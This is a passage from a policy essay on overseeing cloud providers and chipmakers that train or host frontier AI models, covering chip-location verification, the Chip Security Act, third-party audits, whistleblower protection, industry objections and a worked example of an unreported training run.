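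If the regulator decided on a licence only after customers had come to depend on the data centre, the licence would be as hard to refuse as GCC High's approval was. Heim and colleagues would put the responsible authority in the Commerce Department, which already deals with these companies. But the department also promotes American industry, so it may hesitate to delay a large investment.

Spot checks and a registry of chip sales would test whether providers tell the truth about what they own. If inspectors visited a random tenth of sites each year, a company with missing chips would have a 41% chance of a visit within five years. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would instead require chipmakers to track advanced chips and notify the government if they suspect that prohibited users have them, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access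 to AI chips*. Nvidia could also report falsely under this bill, since it would be informing on its own customers.

The bill allows a chip's location to be verified through inspections, sworn statements from companies, or signals from the chip. In the usual design for signals, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Infobae reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, found this method the cheapest of the options. Knowing a chip's location does not show who is renting it or what model they are training on it, and the bill does not give officials the power to switch off a smuggled chip.

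Nvidia has adopted part of this voluntarily. Some overseas cloud companies that specialise in AI will have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which verifies their chips for Commerce Department audits, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The tool covers more than 100,000 processors. Nvidia decides which customers must install it, and will also visit customers' sites after delivery.

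The most developed plan for outside audits is aimed at AI developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors examine a whole company, including its computing hardware and information security, with access to confidential records and staff. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as governance and security once or twice a year, and examine new models and serious incidents as they arise. A cloud company's buildings and customer checks would mostly fit the slower schedule.

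One auditing proposal defines four levels of assurance. At the highest, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but the proposal describes the top two levels as not yet feasible. If a cloud company and a developer agreed on a false report, that would be this kind of deception, so for now an audit could make such an agreement riskier but could not rule it out.

Brundage and colleagues are also concerned about who pays auditors. They suggest research into payment by insurers, a regulator-administered fund or an industry levy, and say evidence on these alternatives is still limited. In other fields, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An auditor that worked only for the six infrastructure providers, at equal fees, would get 17% from each. To oversee auditors, Brundage and colleagues want a body like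 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal and which can penalise bad auditors.

Qualified people are scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised safety evaluators employ only a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI. There are far more ordinary security auditors, but methods for checking how well model weights are protected are much less mature.

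Whistleblowers could reveal what auditors never see. Heim and colleagues recommend a whistleblower scheme for cloud companies with ties to developers, and Brundage and colleagues propose rewards for people who come forward. California's SB 53 protects some employees of frontier developers who report serious dangers, but it doesn't cover technicians at a company that only rents out machines. California's general whistleblower protections could still help them if they report lawbreaking, but may not if they report poor security that breaks no law. Many employees also own shares in their company, which may discourage them from reporting, and one engineer may see too little to recognise a breach.

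Independence rules would separate the people who invest in a customer from those who check it. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a related conflict of interest at companies such as Scale AI, which sells training data to developers and also ranks their models. It recommends internal barriers like those in finance and public disclosure of financial ties. At a cloud company, such a barrier could mean that nobody who screens Anthropic has pay linked to Anthropic's share price.

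The people who enforce barriers inside a company still report to its chief executive. Nvidia's new chief compliance officer reports to Huang and the board, while its chief security officer and a new vice-president for national security risk report to Huang, according to CBS News. This structure helps little when the concern is Huang's own relationship with a former executive of a customer. Most companies also have not described a strong role for their boards. In SaferAI's scoring of twelve safety frameworks, only OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver got more than 25% for a board committee responsible for AI risk, Stelling and colleagues found.

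The most drastic remedy is to separate providers from the AI developers they own or invest in. Heim and colleagues suggest limiting the partnerships most likely to encourage collusion, including through competition law, and point to industries where a platform's owner may not trade freely on it. A legislature could make Amazon sell its Anthropic shares or make Google split off its AI laboratory. In the example above, selling the stake reduces the cost of reporting from $8 billion to $500 million, and some cost remains because the provider still wants the developer's orders. Separation would also cut developers off from some of their largest investors, and would not by itself improve data centre security.

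### The case against

Nvidia's most general complaint is that rules aimed at AI would also affect the many other uses of its products. When Congress considered the GAIN AI Act, which would have put American buyers of advanced chips ahead of foreign ones, a spokesperson said it would restrict competition in any industry that uses "mainstream computing chips". The company dismissed the Biden administration's diffusion rule, which included security standards for data centres, as "doomer science fiction", according to Gizmodo's *Nvidia Is Not Happy With the Gain AI Act, Says As Much*. Both remarks concerned exports. They give some reason not to require a licence for every data centre, since most have no AI chips, but much less reason not to inspect the few that train frontier models or store their weights.

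Some critics think regulators should focus on models and their users instead. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes that controlling computing power "simply is not suitable" as a broad way to govern AI domestically. Chips that checked their own work for malicious uses would contain, at the very least, a government-mandated security weakness. This argument is persuasive about misuse, because the same chips can run harmful and harmless requests, but less so about theft, which can happen inside the provider's building whatever the model's developer does. The paper itself supports faster building permits for large data centres that meet strict cybersecurity requirements, and calls this "eminently achievable".

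Nvidia itself raised the security objection to built-in controls, saying in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (quoted in Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025). The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill "explicitly forbids" such features. The clause it quotes provides only that the bill may not be read as requiring them, but that is enough to answer Nvidia's objection to this bill. The clause doesn't answer the same objection to Foster's planned licence check, because a chip that can't go online without government permission has something very like a kill switch. In the same statement, Nvidia also called for "independent validation" of product security, which is close to what supporters of outside audits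 want.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says that Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. But two and a half weeks later the company announced that it would require some customers to use its own tracking tool, which makes the industry's doubts less credible.

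Another objection is that existing law is enough. When a member of Congress asked whether gaps in regulation could let foreign adversaries influence American data infrastructure, NVIDIA (2025) answered, "We haven't identified any such gaps". It wanted any further measure to be "narrowly-tailored to a specific issue". The question was about foreign influence, so the answer does not settle whether AI safety law has gaps. Rules for AI developers cover Google's work on Gemini but not the servers it rents to Anthropic. Amazon made a stronger objection in the EU's gatekeeper case, where it complained about overlapping regulation. An AI inspector could address this by accepting recent audits and checking only what they left out, such as whether a technician could copy the model weights.

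Privacy is a more serious problem. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, which argues that identity checks on cloud customers conflict with privacy rules. The paper also calls it doubtful that cloud companies could legally and commercially monitor what customers do on the scale required. Foreign customers have particular reason for concern. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government used a surveillance law to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts.

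An inspector can avoid most of this by examining the provider's locks, logs and procedures rather than its customers' data. To check how well a provider screens customers, the inspector does need to see some customer files, as a bank inspector does. For customers in allied countries, Heim and colleagues suggest that the provider report to the customer's own government, which could then share some information with the US government.

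Heim and colleagues also acknowledge that regulation could keep smaller companies out and strengthen the largest cloud companies. They expect a limited effect, because their rules would apply only to providers that can support training runs costing tens of millions of dollars or more. If compliance cost $50 million a year regardless of a provider's size, it would take about 0.03% of Amazon's cloud revenue and 0.4% of CoreWeave's, based on annualized revenue from the third quarter of 2026. It would take 25% of the revenue of a newcomer earning $200 million a year. CoreWeave could manage that expense, but it might prevent similar companies from starting. Publicly funded inspection, with fees that rise with revenue, would remove much of this problem.

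### One breach under three kinds of oversight

Suppose a law requires developers to report every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and requires cloud companies to report any developer that does not. A cloud company owns 15% of a developer and is preparing to sell the developer's newest model. An engineer at the cloud company sees that the chips performed 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations during the training period, yet the developer has reported nothing.

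The developer says that 30% of the operations went to unrelated experiments, which leaves 9.1 × 10²⁵ for the model, just under the threshold. But judging by the records of traffic between the machines, the experiments probably took only about 10%, which would leave 1.17 × 10²⁶, above the threshold.

Without an outside check, the engineer passes the figures to the compliance team, which asks the developer, receives the 30% explanation and closes the file. Nobody has to lie for this to happen, since the team knows the launch date and has little reason to ask for more evidence. The model goes on sale, and the breach stays hidden unless the engineer speaks out or investigators examine the logs after an accident, if the company still has them.

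The cloud company pays an auditor to test once a year whether it follows its screening procedure. The auditor picks 10 of the 40 largest customers at random, so it has a one in four chance of opening this file. The file contains a question, an answer and a signature, which may be all that the procedure requires. A more careful auditor asks for the traffic records and notices the discrepancy. It might still recommend approval while sharing its doubts privately, as FedRAMP's assessors reportedly did with Microsoft's GCC High.

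Two of the safeguards that Brundage and colleagues propose would help here. Standard contracts could require the auditor to report unresolved discrepancies to the regulator. If the company withheld the traffic records without good reason, the auditor would have to count that against it.

A public inspector receives the totals for all 40 customers and compares them with what the developers have reported, so the inspector finds this case without sampling. The inspector asks the cloud company for its traffic records and the developer for its training logs, separately and on the same day, so that the two cannot agree on an explanation first. The inspector does not need the developer's code or its users' conversations. If the records support the 10% figure, the inspector orders the developer to report the model and investigates why the cloud company accepted 30%. If the experiments did take 30%,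 the inspector closes the case and the developer has an independent finding in its favour.

The inspector could still fail because it lacks staff, because government agencies already depend on the model, or because politics interferes. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that government bodies are more likely than companies to pursue safety free of commercial influence, but officials can have their own reasons to protect a company. Meeks said Huang had told the committees that he got advice from the White House before testifying and that it reminded him to be "thoughtful", WXXI News reported. Representative Brian Mast said Huang also testified that the White House had asked for Nvidia's donation to its new ballroom, reportedly $25 million.

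At the Senate Banking Committee's hearing on 3 December, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of putting national security at risk for profit and asked "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). She and Republican Senator Jim Banks propose giving Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to the export rules. An AI inspector would need similar protection, such as a fixed term and a duty to report its findings to Congress as well as to the president.
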